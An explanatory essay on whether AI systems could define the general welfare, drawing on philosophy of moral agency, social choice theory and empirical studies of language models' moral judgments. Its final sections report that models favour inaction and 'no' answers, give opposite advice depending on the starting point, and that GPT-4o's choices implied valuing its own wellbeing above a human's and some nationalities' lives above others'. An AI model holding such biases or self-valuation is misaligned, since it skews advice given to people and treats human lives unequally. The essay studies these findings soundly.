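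Purves and colleagues give two arguments against autonomous weapons. The first is that moral judgment resists codification, so a machine may be unable to exercise it. The second would apply even to a machine that never made a mistake. They compare such a machine to a sociopathic soldier who obeys the laws of war but is unmoved by the value of human life. Most people would be uneasy about sending him to fight, even if he killed only legitimate targets. They treat this as a serious reason against these weapons, though one that much better results could outweigh.

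The argument extends beyond war. In *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI*, Jenkins and Purves (2016) expect people to hand machines many more moral decisions, including how to distribute benefits and burdens. Setting a severity weight is one such decision.

Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, attributes algorithms' lack of moral reasons to their lack of feeling. Philosophers use "zombie" for an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a person and behaves like one but has no experiences. Véliz's moral zombies would give to charity and betray their friends as people do, without feeling empathy or guilt. She thinks algorithms resemble moral zombies in some of the work they do.

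Véliz starts from the claim that you need to have felt some pain, though not every kind, to understand what it means to hurt someone. She argues that a being that feels nothing cares about nothing, so it has no values, and without values it cannot act for moral reasons. If a robot offers to carry a tired woman's shopping, it does so because it is following an instruction, not because her arms ache. She says the "values" of an unfeeling algorithm are at most items on a list, perhaps with a numerical weight for each.

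That description also fits NICE's severity weights. The committee members have feelings, but they still settle on a number, such as 1.2 or 1.7. Véliz's complaint must therefore be about how someone arrives at the number, and whether any concern for sick people lies behind it. She also wrote that nobody can persuade an algorithm with good reasons. Today's language models often change their answers when a user gives them an argument, but she could reply that a changed answer is not evidence that the model cares.

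Semler thinks a machine could act for moral reasons without being conscious. On this account, a moral agent must be able to act intentionally, use moral concepts, and respond to and understand moral reasons. A machine could know that people in pain want the pain to stop, that causing pain is wrong, and how pain changes what people do. Semler thinks this would be enough for it to know its obligations. People can already understand why it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, although they can't imagine what its suffering is like. Véliz could answer that these people have at least felt some pain themselves. Semler replies that Véliz would then have to explain why moral understanding requires that small amount of experience. Semler admits that nothing that exists now has moral understanding without consciousness, so the claim is partly speculative.

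Even if Véliz is right, her argument may not settle who should have authority, because a law passed for selfish reasons is still valid. If a member of parliament voted for a weight of 1.7 only to please a drug company in her constituency, her vote would still count. Motives do sometimes matter. For example, English courts can quash a minister's decision if she used her powers for an improper purpose. But a machine with no motives cannot have improper ones, although the people who trained it can.

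A procedure can also supply the missing reasons. If parliament examined the machine's proposed weight and adopted it out of concern for severely ill people, the country would be acting for a moral reason, regardless of how the machine had produced the weight. If the weight took effect without anyone adopting it, the process might involve no moral reason at all.

### Taking a machine's word for it

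Suppose the machine judges well and everybody knows it. In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), the philosopher Alison Hills argues that people who simply take a reliable adviser's word on a moral question still lack moral understanding, which is important. In one of her examples, a woman who accepts that eating meat is wrong because a trustworthy friend says so may know that it is wrong without understanding why.

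Hills describes this understanding as a set of abilities, which Semler lists. People who understand why something is wrong can follow another person's explanation and give one in their own words. They can draw the conclusion from the reasons and identify the reasons for the conclusion, including in cases that are similar but not identical. A citizen who knew only that the machine had chosen 1.7 could do none of this. She could not say whether the reasons for 1.7 also supported extra weight for patients who had already endured forty years of pain. If her neighbour could not get a medicine, she could not explain why, beyond telling him that the machine had decided.

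Few people could explain NICE's weights today either. Most people can safely leave them to committee members, economists and patients' groups, who understand the reasons for them and can complain when those reasons no longer apply. The danger is greater when everyone defers to an AI system, including the specialists. Mistakes would be harder to notice, and the next generation would inherit verdicts without the arguments for them. That would be a serious loss even if there is nothing wrong with one person taking a friend's advice.

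The philosopher Paulina Sliwa has a less demanding view of moral understanding. According to Semler, she thinks it consists in knowing right from wrong, which people can often do without being able to explain themselves. If so, a citizen who learned the right answer from a machine might be missing less than Hills thinks. The citizen would still find it hard to defend the answer to a neighbour who disagreed.

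A more practical reply is that a language model could teach people the reasons for a severity weight by explaining it in many ways, answering questions and setting exercises on new cases. People who learned from it would no longer be taking its word, although they would need other sources too, because a model can produce plausible reasons for a bad answer. The law could require a citizens' assembly to defend the weight in its own words, and apply the reasons to an unfamiliar disease, before the weight took effect. This would restore much of the understanding that Hills values, at least among the assembly's members.

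### Who answers for the result

A machine loses nothing if it defines welfare badly. *Why machines cannot be moral* draws on the philosopher Raimond Gaita to argue that moral dilemmas are problems for particular people, and that the force of a moral claim depends partly on the life of the person making it. When a woman who nursed her husband through his last year tells a committee that severe illness deserves more weight, her experience gives her claim a force that the same words from a language model would lack.

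A personal stake better qualifies someone to be a witness than a judge. Courts do not let judges hear cases about their own money, and a committee would not want a widow to decide by herself how much weight her husband's disease should get. A machine's lack of a personal stake could therefore be an advantage, if somebody else were answerable for what it did.

Dai (2024), in *Beyond Personhood*, considers whether a machine could itself be held responsible, using three conditions from the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit. An agent can be held responsible only if it faces a choice between right and wrong, can judge the options, and has enough control to choose between them. Dai thinks AI systems fall short mainly on control, because a system may represent a moral judgment without being able to act on it. A machine with the final say over a severity weight would have more control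 than a chatbot, so giving it that authority might weaken the case that it can't be responsible.

People would still have trouble holding the system to account. Véliz says that punishing a robot would be "mere staging", because locking up something that does not value its freedom does not punish it. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, however, argues that military robots should be able to interpret human blame and respond to it properly. Such a machine would be easier to correct, but the patients it had harmed might want more than a correction. Véliz also worries that blaming machines lets the people who built and installed them escape blame.

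Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *The Responsibilities of Agents*, call one form of this "agency laundering", by analogy with money laundering. They illustrate it with a university department head who wants to abolish a field of study. He could do it himself but fears the reaction, so he appoints a committee whose members he knows will vote for abolition. When people complain, he says it was the committee's decision.

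The same thing could happen with a severity weight. On the definition that Rubel and colleagues give, a health ministry would launder its agency if all of the following were true:

1. The ministry is morally responsible for how the health service treats severely ill people.
2. It gives a language model a part in setting the severity weight.
3. It presents the model as neutral or reliable.
4. By doing so, it hides how far its own choices produced the weight, for example because it picked a model that it expected to favour a low one.
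5. As a result, it fails to give a proper account of what happened.

The last condition separates laundering from honest delegation. Another head of department might expect the committee to vote for abolition but appoint it anyway because he believes in democratic decisions. He owes his colleagues an explanation for delegating the decision, and he can give one. Similarly, a ministry could tell the public why it chose a particular model, what it knew about the model's leanings, and why it thought a machine should set the weight.

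Rubel and colleagues think that public bodies already launder their agency, using software to obscure their responsibility for decisions. Houston's school district used software scores in deciding which teachers to dismiss, and defended the software as a reliable measure of students' progress. But students' progress is a poor guide to the quality of their teacher, so the dismissed teachers did not get a proper explanation. An institution can also shift blame onto an official. If she can veto the machine's decisions but has no time to study them, the public may blame her for failures that the system's designers made almost inevitable.

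A ministry could launder its agency even through a model that judges well, and perhaps more easily, because fewer people would question the results. The best protection is a named person who has to give reasons of her own. Rubel and colleagues approve of a Wisconsin ruling that lets judges consider a computer's risk score when sentencing but requires them to support the sentence with other factors. Under a similar rule, a health minister could defend the severity weight in parliament. But if she could not reject the weight, she could explain only why the machine was in use, and the ministers who installed it might have left office long ago.

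### Outside the community

Abiri raises an objection that would apply even to a fully transparent machine. He argues that law gets its authority from a community whose members work out their shared values by arguing with one another. He draws on Hannah Arendt, who thought that a person making a judgment tries to consider how others see the matter and asks for their agreement, which they are free to refuse. Citizens accept a judge's rulings partly because the judge belongs to the community and has to live in the society those rulings shape. Abiri quotes the legal scholar Robert Post, who says that AI "cannot be a member of any human community".

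Post compares an AI system to a jury that has to decide whether someone acted reasonably but polls the neighbourhood instead. The jury might report local opinion accurately, but it would have avoided its job of reaching its own verdict and standing by it. The comparison applies well to a machine that defines welfare by predicting what the public thinks. Abiri doubts that AI can judge as people do, but his point about membership would count against even a machine that could.

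People sometimes accept judgments from outsiders. Several Caribbean countries still send their final appeals to the Privy Council in London, where most of the judges have never lived under the laws they interpret. Some people in those countries object to this for roughly Abiri's reasons, but local institutions agreed to be bound by the rulings. Abiri could answer that a judge in London can at least come to care about Jamaica and take part in its arguments. But that answer makes membership a matter of degree, and a machine that took part in a country's debates for many years might seem less of an outsider than it does now.

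Abiri mostly uses "legitimacy" to mean perceived legitimacy, which also limits what he has shown. His argument may help predict that people would reject a machine's rulings. To show that they would be right to reject them, he needs the further claim that only members of a community can rightfully make its law.

The AI company Anthropic developed a method called constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to a written list of principles, then learns from an AI system's judgments about which answers fit the principles better. Abiri objects that a private firm chose the principles. He proposes that citizens write them instead, through hearings, assemblies and online consultations, and that every advanced model used in the country be trained on the result. He presents this as a thought experiment because it assumes the technique works as its developers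 claim.

A public constitution would give citizens a real part in shaping the model, and Abiri claims only that it would reduce the problem. But its principles, like the goals Sætra would let voters set, would leave smaller choices such as the severity weight to the model's judgment. According to Abiri's argument, that judgment would come from outside the community. Citizens could leave less to the model by writing a more precise constitution.

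### The faults of officials

Chomanski answers the objection about opacity by noting that human judges are not transparent either, and the same kind of answer applies to many of the other objections. Officials also have biases they don't notice, and members of expert committees seldom suffer for a bad decision. Abiri himself acknowledges that modern states rely on expert opinion most people cannot follow, and that this is acceptable in large part because of the constitutional and administrative law around the experts. If such faults don't disqualify officials, it seems unfair to hold them against a machine.

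This reply works well against doubts about a machine's ability. Nobody expects a minister to have perfect judgment, or checks whether committee members feel sympathy when they vote on a severity weight. If researchers find that a model is biased, they still have to ask whether it is more biased than the people it would replace.

The reply that machines judge no worse than officials is weaker where an official's right to decide never depended on judging well. A minister may be secretive and prejudiced, but she belongs to a government that voters chose and can remove. Showing that a machine is no worse would not give it a similar mandate. A single model that defined welfare for a whole country would also repeat its mistakes everywhere, whereas one official's blind spot affects only the cases that reach her, and a colleague or a court may not share it.

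Better models would answer some of the objections. A model that handled unforeseen cases sensibly would answer Aristotle's point about rules and much of Smith's worry, and clearer explanations would help people understand its advice. If Semler is right, engineers might even build a machine that acts for moral reasons. But no increase in accuracy would give a machine the human life Weizenbaum thought it needed. Hills's worry would become more pressing, because people would have more reason to defer. And engineers could not make the machine a member of the community, since only the community could admit it.

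Véliz's main objection would not apply to a machine that could feel. Such a machine might care about the people it governed, and it would have something to lose if it failed them. But it would also have interests of its own, and Locke distrusted monarchs because he expected their interests to diverge from everyone else's. Supporters of rule by machine can't claim both that the machine has no stake in the outcome and that it will suffer for its mistakes.

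## What theorems about voting and welfare rule out

Even a judge who knew how every policy would affect every person would need a rule for turning that knowledge into a ranking of the policies. Economists call such a rule a social welfare function. Theorems about these rules have been proved, so better models and more data cannot overturn them, though each theorem holds only under its own assumptions.

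### Three policies and four rules

Suppose a country has three groups of equal size and must choose one of three policies. A machine has forecast how well each group would live under each policy, and everyone accepts the forecasts.

| | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 18 | 12 | 16 |
| Group 2 | 18 | 12 | 14 |
| Group 3 | 2 | 10 | 7 |
| Sum | 38 | 34 | 37 |
| Level of the worst-off group | 2 | 10 | 7 |
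| Product | 648 | 1,440 | 1,568 |

A government that wanted the largest total would choose A. One that cared most about the worst-off group would choose B. One that multiplied the three levels would choose C, because a single low number greatly reduces a product. If the groups voted, A would win by two to one.

The forecasts also don't establish whether a point on group 3's scale represents as much welfare as a point on the others'. Suppose each of group 3's points represents three times as much, so that its levels become 6, 30 and 21. The sums are then 42, 54 and 51, and B goes from the smallest total to the largest. The lowest level under each policy becomes 6, 12 and 14, so a government that cares most about the worst-off group switches from B to C. All three products triple, so C's is still the largest, and the vote does not change.

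The product has a different weakness, because it depends on where each scale's zero is. Adding 10 to each of group 3's original levels raises every sum by 10 without changing their order, but the products become 3,888, 2,880 and 3,808, so A wins. Multiplying makes no sense on a scale that goes below zero, such as that of EQ-5D-5L, because two negative levels give a positive product.

A severity weight works the same way as a change of scale. If group 3 were severely ill and its levels were multiplied by 1.2, A and C would tie on 38.4. At 1.7, C would win with 41.9, and at 3, B would win. The totals are the same whether the reason for multiplying is measurement (group 3's points represent more welfare than people had thought) or fairness (the same amount of welfare matters more when it goes to the very ill).

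More research could correct the forecasts, but it could not settle which rule is right. People who favour the sum and people who favour the worst-off group can agree on every number in the table and on what each policy would do, so no observation could prove either side wrong. Research can inform the choice of scale but cannot settle it, because choosing a common measure is part of deciding what welfare is. For example, researchers might find that members of group 3 tend to give low answers on questionnaires, but to convert those answers they would need a measure such as how many years of life people would give up to avoid a condition.

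### Arrow's theorem

A government that tries to avoid these choices by ignoring levels of welfare and using only people's rankings of the options, as elections do, may find that a majority prefers another policy whichever one it adopts. The French mathematician Condorcet showed this in 1785. Suppose there are three groups of equal size. Group 1 prefers A to B to C, group 2 prefers B to C to A, and group 3 prefers C to A to B. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two groups to one.

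The economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any other method would do better. He looked for a rule that turns people's rankings into one ranking for society and meets five conditions, given here in plain words from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014):

1. The rule works for every possible combination of rankings.
2. It always ranks all the options from better to worse, perhaps with ties but never in a cycle.
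3. If everyone prefers one option to another, society does too.
4. Society's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two, not on what they think of a third.
5. There is no "dictator", meaning a person whose preferences always become society's, whatever everyone else prefers.

Arrow proved that if there are three or more options, no rule meets all five.

Most familiar voting methods break the fourth condition. In the seven-voter example, counting points put the citizens' assembly ahead of the machine by nine to eight. If the machine's four supporters had ranked parliament second and the assembly third, the assembly would have scored five and finished behind the machine, even though no voter would have changed their mind about whether the assembly was better than the machine.

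The proof is easiest to see if each group counts as one voter. By the third condition, all three groups together always get their way. The main step shows that whenever a coalition always gets its way, some smaller part of it does too. Suppose groups 1 and 2 always get their way when they agree, and everyone has the preferences in Condorcet's cycle. Groups 1 and 2 both prefer B to C, so society ranks B above C. If society also ranks A above C, group 1 gets its way against both of the others. If it doesn't, society ranks C at least as high as A and therefore B above A, so group 2 gets its way against both of the others.

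Under the fourth condition, a group that wins one such conflict gets its way on every pair of options. Suppose group 1 won, so that society ranked A above C. Now suppose group 1 prefers A to C and C to B, while everyone else puts C above both A and B. Society still ranks A above C, since opinions about B can't affect that ranking, and it ranks C above B because everyone does. So it must rank A above B. But only opinions about A and B may affect how society ranks them, and we have assumed nothing about how the others compare the two. Group 1 therefore gets its way on A and B whatever the others prefer. Similar steps extend its power to every other pair, which makes group 1 a dictator.

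Some decisions don't need the first condition. People choosing a severity weight probably each have a favourite figure and like other figures less the further they are from it. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that if an odd number of voters all have preferences like these, majority voting never produces a cycle, and the middle voter's favourite wins. Arrow's theorem therefore doesn't prevent people from setting one number by vote. It is more of an obstacle to defining the whole of welfare, because people who disagree about health, schools, taxes and friendship may not be able to place the options on a single line.

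### Comparing one person's welfare with another's

A rule that uses only rankings cannot distinguish a mild preference from a desperate one. In the three-policy example, it would take into account that group 3 ranks A last, but not how badly off A would leave that group.

Economists left that information out because Lionel Robbins and others persuaded them in the 1930s that comparing different people's satisfaction had no scientific basis, as Sen (1999) describes in *The Possibility of Social Choice*. "Every mind is inscrutable to every other mind," Robbins wrote. Amartya Sen showed that allowing such comparisons opens a way out of Arrow's result. Measuring how strongly each person feels is not enough unless different people's scales are comparable in some respect. Different rules need different comparisons, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains.

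To use the worst-off rule, a government has to compare levels, for instance to know that group 3 under A is worse off than group 1 under B. To use the sum, it has to compare gains and losses. Moving from A to B gives group 3 eight more points and takes six from each of the others, and somebody has to judge that a point is the same size for every group. Either kind of comparison allows rules that satisfy all of Arrow's other conditions. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, call such richer information the most promising escape from Arrow's theorem. But Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, finds that even if both levels and differences are comparable, the possible rules must ignore a range of concerns about distribution.

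These comparisons depend on what people take welfare to be. If it is a feeling, each person has direct access only to her own. If it is getting what one wants, a government could score each person's favourite option as 1 and least favourite as 0. In the three-policy example, A would then total 2, C about 1.6 and B 1. But this method gives the same score to a person who is happy with cheap food and a person satisfied only by caviar, once each has what they want, and many people would think that unfair. It also hides how badly off group 3 would be under A. If welfare consists of objective goods such as health and income, comparison is easier, but somebody has to choose the goods and decide how much each matters.

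The QALY builds in a comparison of this kind. It counts a year of full health as one QALY no matter who lives it, an equivalence that no study of patients could have established.

People who agree on how to compare welfare can still disagree about which rule to use. Sen gives the example of a person who, because of a disability, gets less enjoyment than others from any given income. A government that maximised total enjoyment would give him a smaller share, because others would get more enjoyment from the money. If he was also the worst off, a government that followed the worst-off rule would give him more.

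### Harsanyi's case for adding up

John Harsanyi, another economist, thought that reason leaves much less choice between the rules. His aggregation theorem, from 1955, concerns decisions under risk. Suppose each person chooses between gambles in the way that standard decision theory counts as rational. Numbers called utilities can then represent her preferences, and the value of a gamble to her is the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose society's preferences meet the same standard, and society is indifferent between two gambles whenever every member is. Harsanyi proved that society's utility must then be a weighted sum of its members' utilities, apart from a constant that makes no difference to the ranking:

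social utility = w₁ × u₁ + w₂ × u₂ + w₃ × u₃

All the weights are positive if society also prefers one gamble to another whenever some people do and nobody prefers the reverse.

The other rules can reject an option that everyone prefers. For example, two people might choose between 4 units of welfare each and a coin toss that gives one of them 10 and the other 0. Each expects 5 on average from the toss, so both prefer it. A government that judged outcomes by the welfare of the worst-off person, or by the product of the two people's welfare, would score either result of the toss as 0 and insist on the certain 4s. A government that added up their welfare would compare 10 with 8 and choose the toss too.

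Harsanyi claimed that his proof needed only respect for unanimous preferences and the rules of rational choice (quoted in Mongin 1994). But someone who cares about inequality can say that the government is right to refuse the toss even though both people want it, because one of them is certain to end up with nothing. She would accept Harsanyi's proof but reject his assumption that society should follow unanimous preferences about gambles.

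Sen raised a different objection, which the economist John Weymark developed. Suppose a woman in group 3 is indifferent between having C for certain and taking a gamble with a 62.5 per cent chance of B and otherwise A. Her utility from C is then 62.5 per cent of the way from A to B, just as 7 is 62.5 per cent of the way from 2 to 10. But her choice might reflect her attitude to risk as well as how good her life would be under each policy. According to this objection, Harsanyi may have shown that society should add up numbers that represent choices between gambles, but he has not shown that those numbers measure well-being. If they don't, he has not defended utilitarianism, the view that the best policy is the one that produces the most total welfare.

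Greaves (2016), in *A Reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen–Weymark Debate on Utilitarianism*, sides with Harsanyi. She denies that there are independently fixed, precise quantities of welfare that the utilities might fail to match. If she is right, Harsanyi's defence of utilitarianism went as far as anyone could coherently ask. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, conceded that an earlier defence had identified a feature of the theory of gambles that he and Sen had overlooked, but it did not persuade him. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) considered the debate unresolved and tried to answer Sen by adding assumptions to the theorem.

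Even if Greaves is right, the theorem does not fix the weights. Tripling group 3's utilities and dividing its weight by three leaves society's ranking unchanged. A machine with unlimited data on how people gamble could work out each person's utilities on that person's own scale, but somebody would still have to decide how much each person counts.

### A committee that contradicts itself

People who vote on reasons as well as conclusions face another problem. Suppose three committee members are deciding whether to give extra weight to the patients in their seventies who have lived in pain for forty years. All three agree that these patients should get it if and only if past suffering ought to count and they have suffered enough to qualify.

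| | Past suffering ought to count | These patients have suffered enough | They should get extra weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Member 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Member 3 | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member is consistent, but separate majorities accept each of the two reasons while a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. Philip Pettit called this the discursive dilemma. The patients get the extra weight if the committee votes on the reasons, but not if it votes on the conclusion.

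Christian List and Pettit proved in 2002 that changing the voting rule doesn't remove the difficulty. They considered groups that judge two unconnected claims and also whether both are true. No rule for combining the members' judgments can do all of the following: accept any consistent opinions, always give a consistent and complete set of answers, treat all members alike, and treat all claims alike, so that the group's answer on each depends only on who accepts it. Choosing the consistent set of answers closest to the members' own produces a three-way tie here, because adopting any one member's answers leaves a total of four disagreements with the other two.

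A language model that summarised thousands of opinions, as some consultation tools do, could run into the same dilemma. If it gave the majority view on each claim separately, its summary might contradict itself. Removing the contradiction would mean deciding whether the patients got the extra weight, and people who read only the summary would not know that a decision had been made.

### A hundred and one judges

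Condorcet's jury theorem gives a more encouraging result for groups deciding a question with one right and one wrong answer. If each judge has the same better-than-even chance of being right and errs independently, a majority is more likely to be right than any one judge, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. When each judge is right 60 per cent of the time, a majority vote among three judges is right about 65 per cent of the time, and among 101 judges about 98 per cent. When each is right only 40 per cent of the time, a majority vote among 101 judges is right about 2 per cent of the time.

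A government would not get the same benefit by running one language model 101 times if every copy made the same errors. The copies would all be right or all wrong together, so the majority would still be right 60 per cent of the time.

Different models fall somewhere between these extremes. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) contains a formula for how much the share of correct votes varies from one question to the next:

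variance = p(1 − p) ÷ N × (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Here p is each voter's chance of being right and N is the number of voters. The correlation ρ is 0 if their errors are independent and 1 if they always succeed or fail together. With a correlation of only 0.1, the share of correct votes among 101 voters varies as much as it would among about nine independent ones. Adding more voters at that correlation could never reduce the variation below that of ten independent voters.

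Models from different developers share many errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine language models, used to judge other models' answers, provided about as much information as 2.2 independent votes, and the panel did not do meaningfully better than its best member. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a test in which a majority of 15 models was right 84.3 per cent of the time, against 90.5 per cent for the best single model. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model chose the right answer. But the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average, so counting votes often could not identify the right one.

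Human voters are not independent either. In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2019) argue that voters' independence is in tension with their competence. A good newspaper, for instance, makes its readers better informed, but when it is wrong, it misleads them all at once. They accept that larger groups tend to be more reliable but reject the conclusion that huge groups are infallible.

A panel also needs to know how many votes are enough. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) uses the votes of 28 language models on four tasks to work out the best threshold for approval. That threshold depends on how bad a wrong approval is compared with a wrong rejection. For a panel that approves medicines, somebody has to say how much worse it is to refuse a good drug than to pay for a useless one, and the models' voting records do not contain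 that figure.

The theorem's most important assumption, as Dietrich and Spiekermann point out, is that an objectively correct option exists. A forecast of survival meets that assumption, but a severity weight may not. If no single weight is correct, 101 independent judges who settled on 1.7 would show only that they prefer it.

### What the theorems leave open

Arrow called his conditions "value judgments", and people have to make more of them to arrive at a definite rule. Sen compares this to brinkmanship because theorists add conditions until exactly one rule is left, and one condition too many would leave none. An AI system could work out which conditions conflict and how each rule would affect each group, but this analysis would not settle which condition to give up.

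Arrow's impossibility theorem applies to parliaments as well as AI systems, since either would have to break one of his conditions to turn people's rankings into one ranking for society. If the theorem ruled out letting AI define the general welfare, it would rule out letting parliament do so too. The political scientist William Riker took the theorem to show that rule by the will of the people is an incoherent idea. Even if he was right, an AI system would be no better than a parliament at finding the popular will, because there would be none to find.

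A machine could avoid cycles by ignoring people's preferences and imposing its own ranking. It would not count as a dictator in Arrow's sense, because his term covers only people whose preferences go into the rule. But it would break the third condition whenever it ranked B above A and everyone preferred A. A minister who imposed a ranking would also avoid cycles, and would break the third condition in the same circumstances.

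Arrow's "dictator" need not have any power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Zelig, who sits on a committee of three and always adopts the preferences of whoever is next to him. Because he is always in the majority, he meets Arrow's definition, although he controls nothing. The theorem is about how preferences correspond to results, so it cannot establish whether anyone has a right to decide.

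The three groups could vote on which rule to use. If they already knew how each policy would affect them, groups 1 and 2 would vote for the sum, which gives them A, and group 3 would vote for the worst-off rule, which gives it B. Groups 1 and 2 would win again. They might all agree more easily if nobody yet knew which group they would belong to, but a cautious person would still prefer the worst-off rule, and a less cautious one might prefer the sum. Whether group 3 would then have to accept policy A depends on whether the others had the authority to choose the rule for it.

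## Tests of language models as judges of welfare

Theorems apply to every judge, but some judges are better than others, and researchers have tried to find out how good language models are. They have no list of right answers about the general welfare to test the models against, and anyone who wrote one would be taking sides. In mathematics, testers can use problems with known answers, such as FrontierMath, a very hard set published by the research organisation Epoch AI. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on Tier 4, the hardest part, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Because the answers are known, the score measures how often the model was correct.

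Answer keys in mathematics can be wrong too. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes an update that addressed errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. But mathematicians can settle a disputed answer by checking the working, while two people who disagree about a severity weight have no comparable working to check. Astra's skill in mathematics does not carry over to disputes about welfare rules, because the people in those disputes already agree about the arithmetic.

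*Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes MedEthEx, an early program that learned from one medical ethicist's rulings on cases such as a patient refusing treatment, treating those rulings as the correct answers. She rated how strongly each option bore on four duties, including respect for the patient's autonomy, and said which option was right. The program then looked for a rule that explained all her rulings. It could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed, so at best it would predict what its trainer would say.

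Without a key, researchers can still look for faults that would count against a judge on almost any view of welfare. They can test for five things:

1. Consistency. A model that ranks policy A above B and B above C should rank A above C.
2. Freedom from irrelevant influence. The order of the options should not affect the answer.
3. Stability under rewording. The same question in other words should get the same answer.
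4. Even-handedness between people. A person's gain should not count for less because of, say, her nationality.
5. Agreement with informed human judgment. The model's verdicts should resemble those of people who know the subject.

*ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023) calls consistency an uncontroversial ethical requirement, but acknowledges that people often fail to meet it. It is also a weak requirement, since a program that answered "1.2" to every question about severity would pass the first three tests.

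### A preference for doing nothing

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, gave 13 moral dilemmas and 9 conflicts between self-interest and the common good to 285 people from a representative American sample and to GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 (Dolan, 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*). In the dilemmas, one of which was about allowing medically assisted suicide, the models recommended inaction more often than people did, even when acting would help more people. Unlike people, the models also leaned towards answering "no", so rewording a question to swap the meanings of "yes" and "no" could reverse their advice. The researchers found both biases in the models again in a second study with 474 new participants and a third with everyday dilemmas from Reddit.

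Either bias would matter in a health service. Suppose a ministry tells a model that the severity weight is 1.2 and asks whether to raise it to 1.7, then tells the model that the weight is 1.7 and asks whether to cut it to 1.2. If the answer is no both times, the model's advice supports whichever weight was already in place.

The models favoured inaction whether or not the action would break a moral rule, so their preference is hard to justify by the view, held by many philosophers, that doing harm is worse than allowing it. It could also be defended on the grounds that governments have good reasons not to change rules too often, but no moral theory gives a reason to prefer the word "no".

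To find the cause of the biases, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1: one that had only learned to predict text, one that its developer had trained further as a chatbot, and one that researchers had trained on data from psychology experiments. Only the chatbot showed strong biases. Maier told Dolan that the biases came from efforts to make the model behave as the company and its users thought a good chatbot should. Raters judging one answer at a time could not see that the model had said the opposite to somebody else.

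All four of those models are now old. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, tested newer ones on 218 pairs of dilemmas. In one pair, a driver has hit a deer and badly injured it. In the first version, a friend who knows how to kill it humanely will do so only if asked, and the question is whether the driver should ask him. In the second, the friend is about to kill it, and the question is whether the driver should stop him. Someone who thinks the deer should die will answer yes and then no, while someone who thinks it should live will answer no and then yes. A model that answers no both times chooses inaction, whether the deer lives or dies as a result.

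| Model | Inaction both times | Action both times | Same outcome favoured both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6.0% | 8.7% | 85.3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 11.9% | 14.7% | 73.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.9% | 0.5% | 81.7% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 22.0% | 1.8% | 76.2% |
| GLM-4.6 | 25.2% | 2.3% | 72.5% |

So these models reversed their view of the right outcome on roughly one pair in five when the starting point changed. This would happen less often in ordinary use, because Lee and colleagues picked dilemmas on which simulated philosophers of different schools disagreed. On a random sample from the wider pool, the five models chose inaction both times in 7.5 per cent of pairs on average, against 16.6 per cent on the selected ones. The test also can't separate the two biases that Cheung and colleagues found, since its "no" answers always mean inaction. It had no human participants, so only the older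 models have been shown to be worse than people in this respect.

Lee and colleagues tried to remove the bias by changing the instructions given to a separate group of eight mostly smaller models. Asking the models to reason step by step cut the share of double inaction from 30 to 14 per cent, but the share of double action rose from 6 to 14 per cent, which offset about half of the improvement. Asking a model to give a tentative answer, argue against it and then decide raised double inaction to 40 per cent. A ministry that told its model to consider the other side might therefore get more biased advice.

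### Prices on people's lives

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025), the best-known study of what models value, found the models surprisingly consistent. The researchers had 23 models choose between pairs drawn from 500 descriptions of possible states of the world, swapping the order of the options to cancel out any preference for the first. They then gave each outcome a score and checked whether the scores predicted choices they had held back. The predictions were better for more capable models, and the largest models ranked three outcomes in a circle (preferring A to B, B to C and C to A) less than 1 per cent of the time.

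But a consistent ranking can be consistently unfair. To see how models traded off lives in different countries, Mazeika and colleagues varied the number of people and fitted a curve for each country:

value = a × ln(number of people) + b

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and a and b are numbers the researchers estimated from the model's choices. If a is 1 for two countries and b is 2.3 higher for the first, one life there is worth ten in the second, because ln 10 is about 2.3. GPT-4o's choices implied that one Japanese life was worth roughly ten American lives. They also implied that its own wellbeing was worth more than a middle-class American's. If asked directly, the model might have denied preferring one country's people to another's.

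If we take the scores at face value, each doubling of the number of people saved also adds the same amount of value, so saving 2,000 people instead of 1,000 adds only as much as saving two instead of one. A health service that weighed lives this way would put little value on the last thousand patients it could save. This would be a poor way to define welfare even if the model treated every nationality alike.

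Newer models are just as consistent in this kind of test. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) repeated the procedure on seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, with choices about religions, animal species, countries and public policies. The scores predicted 94.4 per cent of the held-back choices. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) studied what models chose to do and confirmed the link between capability and consistency, but it also cites work from the same year that found only moderate consistency.

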